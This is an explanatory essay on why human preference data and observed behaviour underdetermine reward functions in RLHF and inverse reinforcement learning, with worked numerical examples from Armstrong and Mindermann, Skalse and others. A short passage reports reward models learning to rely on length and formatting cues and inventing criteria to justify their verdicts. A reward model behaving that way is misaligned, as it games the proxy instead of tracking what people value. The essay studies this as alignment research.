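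Consider answers that are either correct ($a = 1$) or wrong ($a = 0$), and either long ($l = 1$) or short ($l = 0$). Every comparison in the preference data sets a correct long answer against a wrong short one. This could easily happen if a strong system wrote one answer in each pair and a weak system wrote the other. Three reward functions are on offer. One is $2a$, which values only correctness. Another is $2l$, which values only length, and the last is $a + l$, which values both equally. All three give the correct long answer a reward of 2 and the wrong short one a reward of 0, so they predict the same choices. They predict different choices when the correct answer is the short one:

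| Reward function | Correct long chosen over wrong short | Correct short chosen over wrong long |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $2l$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $a + l$ | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Neither held-out data nor a million more comparisons of the same kind would distinguish the three functions. If a developer holds back a tenth of the comparisons, those will also pair correct long answers with wrong short ones, so the three functions will have the same likelihood and accuracy on them.

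Now suppose that the developer collects ten comparisons between a correct short answer and a wrong long one, and people choose the correct answer in nine. Under $2a$, the probability of these ten choices is $0.88^9 \times 0.12$. Under $2l$ it is $0.12^9 \times 0.88$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\left(\frac{0.88}{0.12}\right)^{8} = \left(e^{2}\right)^{8} = e^{16} \approx 8.9 \text{ million}.$$

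The exact probabilities are 0.8808 and 0.1192, whose ratio is $e^2$. Under $a + l$ each option has a probability of 0.5, so the probability of the ten choices is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Under $2a$ it is about 0.038, 39 times as high. If the three functions were equally credible beforehand and the ten choices were independent, the odds favour $2a$ over $2l$ by about 8.9 million to 1 and over $a + l$ by about 39 to 1.

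The choice of function would matter a great deal in later training. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give each of the four kinds of answer and is trained with $\beta = 1$. If the reward is $2a$, it ends up giving correct answers 88 per cent of the time. If the reward is $a + l$, it gives correct answers 73 per cent of the time. If the reward is $2l$, it still gives correct answers only 50 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of its answers are long.

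Even the ten new choices leave some ambiguity, because there are more than three candidates. The best-fitting weighted sum of correctness and length is about $2.1a - 0.1l$, and ten choices cannot distinguish it from $2a$. A network also isn't limited to weighted sums. Starting from $2a$, it could add 10 to the score of every correct short answer and every wrong long answer. Its predictions about the two kinds of comparison would stay the same, because in each comparison either both scores rise by 10 or neither changes. But the network would now score wrong long answers at 10 and correct long answers at 2. To rule this out, the developer would need comparisons between the two groups, such as a correct long answer against a wrong long one.

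Something like this happens in practice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, warn that when developers reward a generative reward model only for correct verdicts, it learns to rely on cues such as length and formatting, and to make up plausible criteria that justify them. Their remedy adds information about why one answer is better. The model must list the differences between two answers and mark which ones matter before it decides. During training it earns a reward only for a correct verdict, and a larger one if its list closely matches reference evidence. That evidence comes from a larger language model's analysis of the same pair, which the researchers kept only if its verdict agreed with the human label.

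Their larger model scored 76.1 per cent on RM-Bench, a test that penalises reward models for being swayed by style, and beat the other models in their comparison. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had already scored 82.4 per cent, which shows that a model trained only to predict choices can do fairly well at ignoring style. The gap does not show that reasons are useless, because the two models differ in their base models as well as their data.

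*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models to patterns in the order of people's choices. If a person tends to repeat their last choice, a model can easily predict the next one without any account of how they weigh the options. A correct prediction of this kind would reveal little about what the person values.

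### Where the analogy is weaker

Roberts and Pashler mainly criticised theories that were fitted and judged on the same data. Developers normally test a reward model on held-out choices after fixing its parameters, so the model could fail the test. A model that had merely memorised its training data would do no better than guessing on new pairs. Accuracy well above 50 per cent on held-out choices is therefore evidence that the model has learned regularities in how people choose.

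But it is evidence only about the kinds of pairs that the test contains. In the example, the functions $2a$ and $2l$ agree on every tested pair, and neither overfits, since neither has fitted any noise. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* found a related problem when it compared models of how people judge pictures. Making the models more adjustable improved their predictions of judgements of new pictures, but made it harder to tell which model had generated the data. Equalising the number of adjustable parameters did not help. One of the paper's suggestions is to choose pictures on which the models disagree, much as the ten extra comparisons used correct short answers to distinguish $2a$ from $2l$.

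A better objection to the analogy is that training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit than others. Suppose a developer trains a reward of the form $w_a a + w_l l$ by starting both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusting them to make the recorded choices more probable. In every comparison the two answers differ equally in correctness and length, so each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount. The weights therefore stay equal, and training arrives at $a + l$, never at $2a or 2l$, which fit just as well. Zhao calls such effects implicit regularization. The functions a network can represent therefore include some that training won't produce.

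This built-in preference makes the result more predictable, but it need not favour what people value. Suppose the base model represents length twice as strongly as correctness, so that the network receives $a$ and $2l$ instead of $a$ and $l$. Each adjustment then changes the weight on length by twice as much, and that weight also multiplies a number twice as large. Training produces $0.4a + 1.6l$. This function still gives the correct long answer a reward of 2, but it predicts that people will choose a correct short answer over a wrong long one 23 per cent of the time. If the base model instead represents correctness twice as strongly, training produces $1.6a + 0.4l$ and the prediction is 77 per cent. Because the preference data are the same in both cases, the base model alone causes the difference.

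Large networks can represent more than a weighted sum of two features, and a base model that has read widely may represent correctness well. That would be a good reason to expect sensible scores outside the preference data, but a reward model's fit to people's choices would not show that its base model does this. To measure flexibility, Roberts and Pashler proposed varying every parameter over its full range, which for a network would include countless functions that training never reaches. A fairer method is to repeat the training with different seeds and base models and record how far the scores differ on answers unlike those in the preference data.

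## The view that choices cannot reveal values without assumptions about human error

In the earlier example, ten extra comparisons were enough to distinguish a judge who values correctness from one who values length. That result relied on the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all errors as random. But people also make systematic errors. A judge who cares only about correctness may still lean towards longer answers, so the judge's choices reflect both a value and a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record of behaviour cannot separate the value from the bias without assumptions about how people make errors.

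### Three judges who make the same choices

Take a judge who values a correct answer at 2, a wrong one at 0, and length not at all. Length nevertheless sways this judge as much as 1 point of value would. With $a$ for correctness and $l$ for length, as before, the judge chooses as if each answer had the score

$$s = 2a + l,$$

and picks answer A over answer B with probability $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. The judge picks a correct short answer over a wrong long one 73 per cent of the time. The judge also picks a correct long answer over a correct short one 73 per cent of the time, although the two are equally good by the judge's own values.

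An unbiased judge who values correctness at 2 and length at 1 also gives each answer the score $s$, and so makes the same choices with the same probabilities. The same is true of a judge who values only length, at 1, but is biased towards correctness by 2 points, perhaps out of habit from marking exams. No comparison between answers can distinguish the three judges, even if the developer collects every kind of pair that was missing from the earlier example.

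Yet the three judges would be best served by different answers. To see this, let $a$ be the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and $l$ its length as a share of the maximum:

| Answer | $a$ | $l$ | Value to the first judge, $2a$ | Value to the second, $2a + l$ | Value to the third, $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.0 | 0.0 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 0.6 |
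| Long | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | **1.0** |

The first judge should get the brief answer, the second the medium one and the third the long one. An ordinary reward model fitted to their choices would learn the reward $2a + l$ and give all three the medium answer. This happens because the Bradley–Terry model treats every systematic influence on a choice as a value.

The same trick works for any reward function $r$. If the bias is $s - r$, then value and bias add up to $s$, and the choices stay the same. A judge who values insults at 5 points but has a 5-point bias against picking them would make the same choices as an unbiased judge who values them at 0.

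### Every reward function is compatible with every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point for behaviour in general. A person's policy $\pi$ specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the person turns their reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. A planner–reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

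Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

The theorem is troubling even without the extreme case of a planner that ignores the reward function, which one might say is hardly a planner. The three judges all respond sensibly to their values, since each is more likely to pick an answer the more they value it, but the choices still fit any reward function. Likewise, a chess player who loses every game may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose.

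Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen. No developer knows this much. The observer's predictions are therefore perfect, on held-out data and under any distribution shift. Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, and others disappear when one watches a person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the theorem remains even when the observer knows everything the person would ever do.

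The difficulty can also be put in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains some behaviour, one needs the probability of the behaviour given that function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The last term is how likely each planner was to begin with. Without it the sum cannot be calculated, and behaviour alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They call an assumption that fills the gap, by specifying what counts as a person's value and what counts as their mistake, a normative assumption. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to RLHF, where someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence how the AI system will behave later.

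Economists who want to design policies that correct people's mistakes face the same problem, because they have to infer both preferences and departures from rationality from the same choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) calls this a "severe identification problem" and says the field has failed to deal with it.

### Half of the worst possible regret

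An AI system that cannot narrow down the reward function might still look for a cautious policy that does fairly well under all the possible ones. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies a system whose observed rewards may differ arbitrarily from the true ones. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. They proved that for every policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to behaviour that may have any relation to a person's values.

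The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reverse of $R$ is $1 - R$, and a policy that earns a total of $G$ over $t$ steps under $R$ earns $t - G$ under the reverse. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could earn under $R$. The policy's two regrets then add up to

$$(M - G) + \big((t - m) - (t - G)\big) = M - m.$$

Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 9 under $R$ and the worst earns 1. A policy that earns 6 has a regret of 3. Under the reverse of $R$, the same policy earns 4 and the best policy earns 9, so its regret is 5. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 8, so at least one of them must be 4 or more. If $R$ has the widest gap between best and worst of all the reward functions, 8 is also the largest regret that any policy could have under any of them.

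*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar limit with a system that can be in either of two states, only one of which has any value. If the system has no information about which one, it can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

The bound concerns the worst case, and it depends on treating both members of each pair as plausible. A developer who is sure that people do not value the opposite of what they seem to value can rule out many of the reversed functions. That confidence may well be justified, but it is an assumption about how people err. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, published its reviews. One reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong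 and Mindermann to put more weight on their result about simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this rule, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd pairs are very simple.

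In one explanation that fits a person's choices, the planner ignores the reward function and always returns the person's actual policy. The reward is zero for everything, which would mean that the person wants nothing.

Another explanation of the person's behavior combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Under this explanation the person is perfectly rational, so someone who trips on the stairs must have wanted to trip.

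The last one reverses both signs. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does, so the person consistently fails at everything.

A program for any of these absurd pairs needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can have a much shorter program, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits and applying a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits. If the extra lines take 200 bits, an absurd pair takes 1,000,200 bits, which is at most 300 more than the shortest compatible pair.

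The lengths depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program. For any two languages, the difference in length has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations that build the absurd pairs, such as finding the action with the highest reward, have short programs. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, someone who chose a language because it made the correct pair short would already have to know the correct pair.

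Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair 300 bits shorter than the absurd ones would be about $10^{90}$ times as probable. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the correct pair is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a correct pair has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number if those digits are high, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair must specify how much of each price is due to bias, while the policy contains only the prices.

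Critics reply that this shows only that the correct pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. If people's behaviour does come from values and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might work by computing those values and biases. The absurd pairs would then contain the correct pair and be slightly longer. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where one could describe the history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor fails there. The NeurIPS reviewer raised a related worry that the submitted version assumed the pattern of human bias remains complex even for someone who knows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation satisfied the reviewer, but the premise remains unproved.

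The critics' objections are weaker against a fourth rival, the correct pair with both signs reversed. This pair assigns a person the opposite of their actual values and a planner that always works against those assigned values. In the example of the judges, it describes someone who values wrong answers and reliably picks the answer they value less. Its program differs from the correct pair's only by two minus signs, so a preference for short programs hardly favours either pair, however complex the correct one is.

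A developer could exclude this rival by simply assuming that people tend to pursue what they value. But excluding particular pairs does little to solve the problem. If the developer also bans planners that ignore the reward function everywhere, a planner that ignores it in half of all situations and is greedy in the other half may be almost as short. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and argue that similar constructions get around them.

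It is less clear how far the result extends to neural networks. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the proof, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah warns in a note above it that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Training a network doesn't search for the shortest program, and a developer who trained a planner and a reward function together might get something better or worse than the absurd pairs. Shah still takes the result as a hint that other preferences for simplicity would also fail.

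### Why preferences differ from theories in physics

Physicists can tolerate theories that no observation could distinguish, because such theories make the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but an engineer who believed in the angels would put a satellite into the same orbit.

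Two sets of preferences can predict the same behaviour equally well but lead an AI system to act differently when it maximises them. A comment below the post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning. This person may want the coffee, or may want to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. An assistant will make more coffee if it accepts the first account, and help the person cut down if it accepts the second. The person's behaviour is also compatible with a less welcome account, in which they want heroin and are mistaken in not having tried it. A system might conclude this because most people who tried heroin would go on to behave as if they wanted it.

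Another comment points out an exception in physics, where someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed, even though the theories make the same predictions. For an AI system that maximises inferred preferences, the choice of theory always matters in this way, because the system acts on the preferences, which the predictions don't determine.

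This makes the problem worse than the one Roberts and Pashler raised. They objected that a good fit often rules out too little, and a researcher can answer that objection by finding a test that the rival theories would fail, such as the ten extra comparisons. But each possible record of choices is equally likely from all three judges, so even ten million comparisons would not change the odds between them. A psychologist who only wanted to predict the next choice could use any of the three accounts, but a developer who wants to train a policy has to pick one.

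### What restricted models of error can show

Researchers who infer preferences in practice get round the theorem by limiting the planners they consider. Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists and computer scientists both usually assume that people maximise expected reward, and attribute the randomness in people's behaviour to factors the researcher can't see. These assumptions can work well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers value in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most drivers know their own roads, so the assumption that they choose sensibly is close to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such methods succeed on many well-defined problems.

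If researchers restrict both the planner and the reward function, behaviour can count against the assumption that someone is rational. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers who cannot pay attention to everything on the road. The researchers tried to explain one such driver as a fully attentive person with unusual tastes, by adding a reward or penalty for driving over ice and another for driving over ice between traffic cones. In the scenario they chose, no values of the two extra rewards reproduced the driver's behaviour. But the test works only because the researchers limited themselves to two extra rewards. With a reward function of any shape, they could have given the driver 1 point for every action taken, and the attentive account would have fitted perfectly.

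Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that even a simple and realistic bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, learns from the results, and sometimes misperceives them. Suppose the user notices 80 per cent of successes and mistakes 10 per cent of failures for successes. If two options really succeed 90 and 50 per cent of the time, the user will experience success rates of 73 and 45 per cent. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 73 and 45 per cent of the time would behave identically, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is biased.

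The result is better for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more heavily the surer they are. If the observer can arrange a long enough run of failures, an unbiased user will give up on the option, while a biased user will probably stay with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify the bias with as little error as one likes if the user starts out confident enough in the option. But they specify in advance how confirmation bias distorts what people see, and the test gives no information about a bias that does not depend on belief. Intervening can therefore distinguish between kinds of error that the researcher has already described.

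### Do people agree on what counts as a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion may seem at odds with everyday life, where people constantly work out what others want. If someone puts salt in their coffee and grimaces, nobody concludes that they like salty coffee. People also recognise their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised the choice to fit the rule.

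Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people's judgements of one another often coincide. They infer that people must share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. This seems right, and it makes their conclusion less bleak than it first appears, because a developer could try to use the assumptions people already share. It still supports their main point, because people did not get those assumptions from watching choices alone.

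The agreement has limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument. Where people agree only in part, a developer may have to settle for weaker assumptions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, find that when the presentation of options affects people's choices, stronger assumptions identify their preferences fully and weaker ones only partially.

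### Labelled examples of motivation

A system might also learn from examples what counts as wanting something, as a new employee learns what counts as a fault in a machine. People would label some episodes as someone getting what they wanted, and others as slips, habits or misunderstandings. The system would form a category from these labels, with some unclear borderline cases, as most categories have. It would not need to split all human behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

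The theorem does not rule this out, because the labels add information that the behaviour does not contain. Armstrong said in a 2020 talk that a system cannot learn preferences without any supervision, but might with some. Armstrong was worried about where the supervision comes from. If a programmer builds a clickbait filter and it removes a good article, the programmer will call this a bug and fix it. But no fact about the software makes the article good, so the fix adds the programmer's own values to the system. This usually works because people's values are similar, but it works less well where they differ.

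The remaining dispute is about how many labels or assumptions would be enough. In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. The reader argued that this one choice, taken at face value, counts against any account on which the person would rather have been stabbed, and that a few more such examples would remove most of the dangerous reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular absurd function is easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, and that adding enough examples to leave only a safe one would amount to writing the reward function by hand. Neither had a measure of how much each example rules out, and the theorem does not provide one because it concerns an observer with no labels.

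### Looking inside the decision

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, so evidence about how they reached it may help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and think she probably will, because Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think she probably will, because he seems confident. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to match the bet.

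If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could tell the two versions apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if that chance is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if it is below a half. The theorem is about policies, so it does not cover evidence about the procedure itself, such as brain activity or the order in which people look at information.

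Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but add that someone has to interpret the evidence. The procedure is easy to read only because its parts have names such as "chance of winning", and the parts of a brain have no labels. Even a complete description of an agent may not settle what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another, and there is nothing more to know about it. One can say that it always wanted to press the first button and the switch forces it to stop, that it always wanted to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it wants.

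People are far more complicated than this agent, which may help, because a single account has to fit all of a person's memories, plans and regrets. Psychologists have also spent decades sorting behaviour into preferences and biases. In the 2020 talk, Armstrong hoped that a modest set of starting assumptions would let an AI system use that research, and guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be hard and the rest easy.

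## The view that only some differences between reward functions matter

If researchers knew exactly how people's values produce their choices, errors included, that would answer Armstrong and Mindermann. But many reward functions would usually still fit the choices, however many a developer collected. On one view, this does no harm, just as believing in invisible angels need not stop Armstrong's engineer from putting a satellite into the right orbit. A developer wants a reward function for some use, such as training a policy, and loses nothing by picking the wrong one if all the functions that fit would lead to the same policy.

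Economists have long taken this view of utility. They treat two utility functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, because both lead to the same choices between gambles. Which of the two is the true one therefore makes no difference to what anyone will do.

### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse and colleagues turn this view into a test. Every data source sorts reward functions into groups, with two functions in the same group if they would produce the same data, however much of it one collected. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting an invariance partition. Every use of a reward function also sorts them, with two functions in the same group if they lead to the same result. The data are good enough for the use when each group left by the data lies wholly inside one group of the use. If $f(R)$ stands for the data that a reward function $R$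 would produce, and $g(R)$ for the result of using it, the condition is

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Three reward functions each score answers A, B and C to one prompt. We could use a reward function to return the best answer, or to choose between a plan that produces B for certain and one that produces A or C with equal probability.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Best answer | Better plan | Chance of choosing A over B |
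|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | A | B for certain | 0.73 |
| 13, 12, 10 | A | B for certain | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 0 | A | A or C | 0.88 |

If people always pick the answer with the higher reward, the data determine only the order of the answers, which is the same in all three rows. That is enough to find the best answer but not the better plan. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the data distinguish the last row from the first two. They do not distinguish the first two from each other, but those rows rank the plans the same way, so the ambiguity does not affect the choice of answer or plan.

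Information lost at one stage also can't be recovered at a later one. For example, if a dataset records only the order of the answers, nobody can calculate from it which plan is better.

### Constants that cancel

The first two rows differ by a constant of 10, which doesn't change the predicted choices because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. Each prompt $x$ can have its own constant, $c(x)$, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. The constant also cancels when the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty. It multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes that factor.

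Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes advantage of this. It skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference data directly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that any policy trained to the optimum implies a reward of

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so DPO never needs it.

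In Rawat's example, someone decides whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping it has a reward of 1.0 and replacing it −0.5. At high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. The rewards recovered from the trained policy, leaving out the $Z$ term, are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. All four numbers have changed, but keeping the engine still beats replacing it by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so the decisions are the same.

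The recovered scores would mislead anyone who compared them across mileages. The score for keeping a high-mileage engine is slightly higher than the score for keeping a low-mileage one, although the true rewards are 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. An operator who blocks every chatbot answer that scores below a fixed threshold is similarly comparing scores across prompts. Preference data that only compare answers to the same prompt do not support this use, even if they are adequate for training a policy.

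### Rewards along the way

Many tasks take several steps, and then more can change without any effect on the best policy. Call each situation a state and each full sequence of states and actions a trajectory. A discount of 0.9 means that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

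$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount.

Suppose a robot goes from a start through a middle state to a finish. The middle state has a potential of 10 and the others have 0. Entering the middle state adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and the two changes add up to $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ when measured from the start. Someone who read the new reward function might think its owner loved arriving at the middle state and hated leaving it, though the total for the trip hasn't changed.

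The same cancellation happens on any route. All that survives over a full trajectory is the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does next. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping therefore never changes which policies are best. A prompt's constant is the simplest example, with a potential at the prompt and none once the answer is complete. (A constant added to every step is another matter in tasks of varying length, where longer trajectories collect more of it.)

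### Rewards that depend on the outcome

An action can have more than one outcome, and a person may care which one occurs. The driver who takes the bridge every morning might find it clear half the time and jammed half the time. A driver who doesn't mind jams might have a reward of 1 for either outcome, while one who hates them might have 2 for a clear bridge and 0 for a jam. The average reward is 1 for both drivers, so they make the same choices between the bridge and other routes.

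Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. It moves reward from one outcome of an action to another while keeping the average fixed. It is harmless as long as the odds stay the same. If the bridge becomes jammed 90 per cent of the time, it is still worth 1 to the first driver but only $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.2$ to the second. If the tunnel is always worth 0.5, the first driver should stay with the bridge and the second should switch to the tunnel.

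### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function remain possible even with unlimited data of several kinds. They assume that the choice model is correct and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same.

| Data | What remains ambiguous | Enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
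| Demonstrations by a planner with known noise | Potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything but their order | Not always |

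This supports the view. Most of these data fall far short of identifying the reward function, but they are enough for its most common use.

A perfect planner's choices show which actions are best but little about the others. Rewards of 5, 4 and 0 for three answers would produce the same demonstrations as rewards of 5, 0 and 4. The difference doesn't matter if training finds the best answer, but training often stops short of the optimum. A policy that settles on the second answer would lose 1 point under the first function and 5 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a perfect planner's behaviour never guarantees the right ranking of all policies, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions. If a planner makes mistakes at known rates, its choices reveal the whole ranking,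 because it chooses worse actions less often.

Comparisons of parts of trajectories leave the least ambiguity because they can include comparing a single step with nothing happening at all, which has a reward of zero. If people prefer the step 88 per cent of the time, its reward is 2, with no unknown constant. People who compare two chatbot answers are not asked this kind of question. They also don't compare trajectories that start from different prompts, so each prompt keeps its own unknown constant.

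Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are, as the 0.73 and 0.88 did above, while a judge who never errs reveals only their order. Occasionally the order is enough to work out the ratio between two rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 1.9. With a discount of 0.9, taking the small reward twice in a row is worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so a judge who is indifferent between that and taking the large reward once has revealed the ratio. Other environments have no such ties. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

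### Comparing two reward models fairly

If some differences are harmless, the raw gap between two models' scores is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Skalse and Abate remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from each reward function, rescale what is left, and then measure the distance between the results. For one prompt with three answers, this means subtracting each model's average score from its scores and dividing the results by their overall size. A model that scores the answers 2, 1 and 0 is then at distance 0 from one that scores them 104, 102 and 100, and at distance 1, the maximum, from one that scores them 0, 1 and 2.

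A distance of 0 means that the two models rank all policies the same way, but RLHF can still produce different policies from them because it weighs the size of the scores against the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, training on the first model multiplies the odds of the best answer against the worst by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and training on the second multiplies them by $e^4$, or about 55. A developer who switched to the second model would have to double $\beta$ to get the same policy. So whether the scale of a reward function matters depends on how it is used, even within one environment.

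### When the environment changes

A learned reward function may not carry over to a new environment, although researchers once expected reward functions to do this especially well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the learned reward function still applies. A person's true reward function may well have this advantage. But a learned one is only one of those that fit the data, and functions that implied the same choices in the old environment may imply different choices in the new one, as the two drivers' did when the bridge became busier.

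Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For any choice of numbers, one for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function that the old data could not exclude gives those actions those average rewards in the new environment. The proof uses two equations for each action, one to keep the old average fixed and one to set the new average. An action with two possible outcomes has two rewards to adjust, which is enough to satisfy both equations.

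Even a small change in the environment is enough. Suppose the chance of a jam on the bridge rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Rewards of 5,051 for a clear bridge and −5,049 for a jam then average −100 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate add that, however similar the two environments are, every group of reward functions consistent with such data contains some that are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows.

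These worst cases require stronger feelings about a traffic jam than anyone has. If the developer knows that both rewards lie between −10 and 10, the average at the new odds must lie between 0.82 and 1.18, close to the old value of 1, so a small change in the odds does little harm. At a 90 per cent chance of a jam, though, the same limits allow any average from −6.2 to 8.2. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against expecting a guarantee from the data alone, but a weaker one against reusing a reward function after a modest change when there is other evidence about the size of the rewards.

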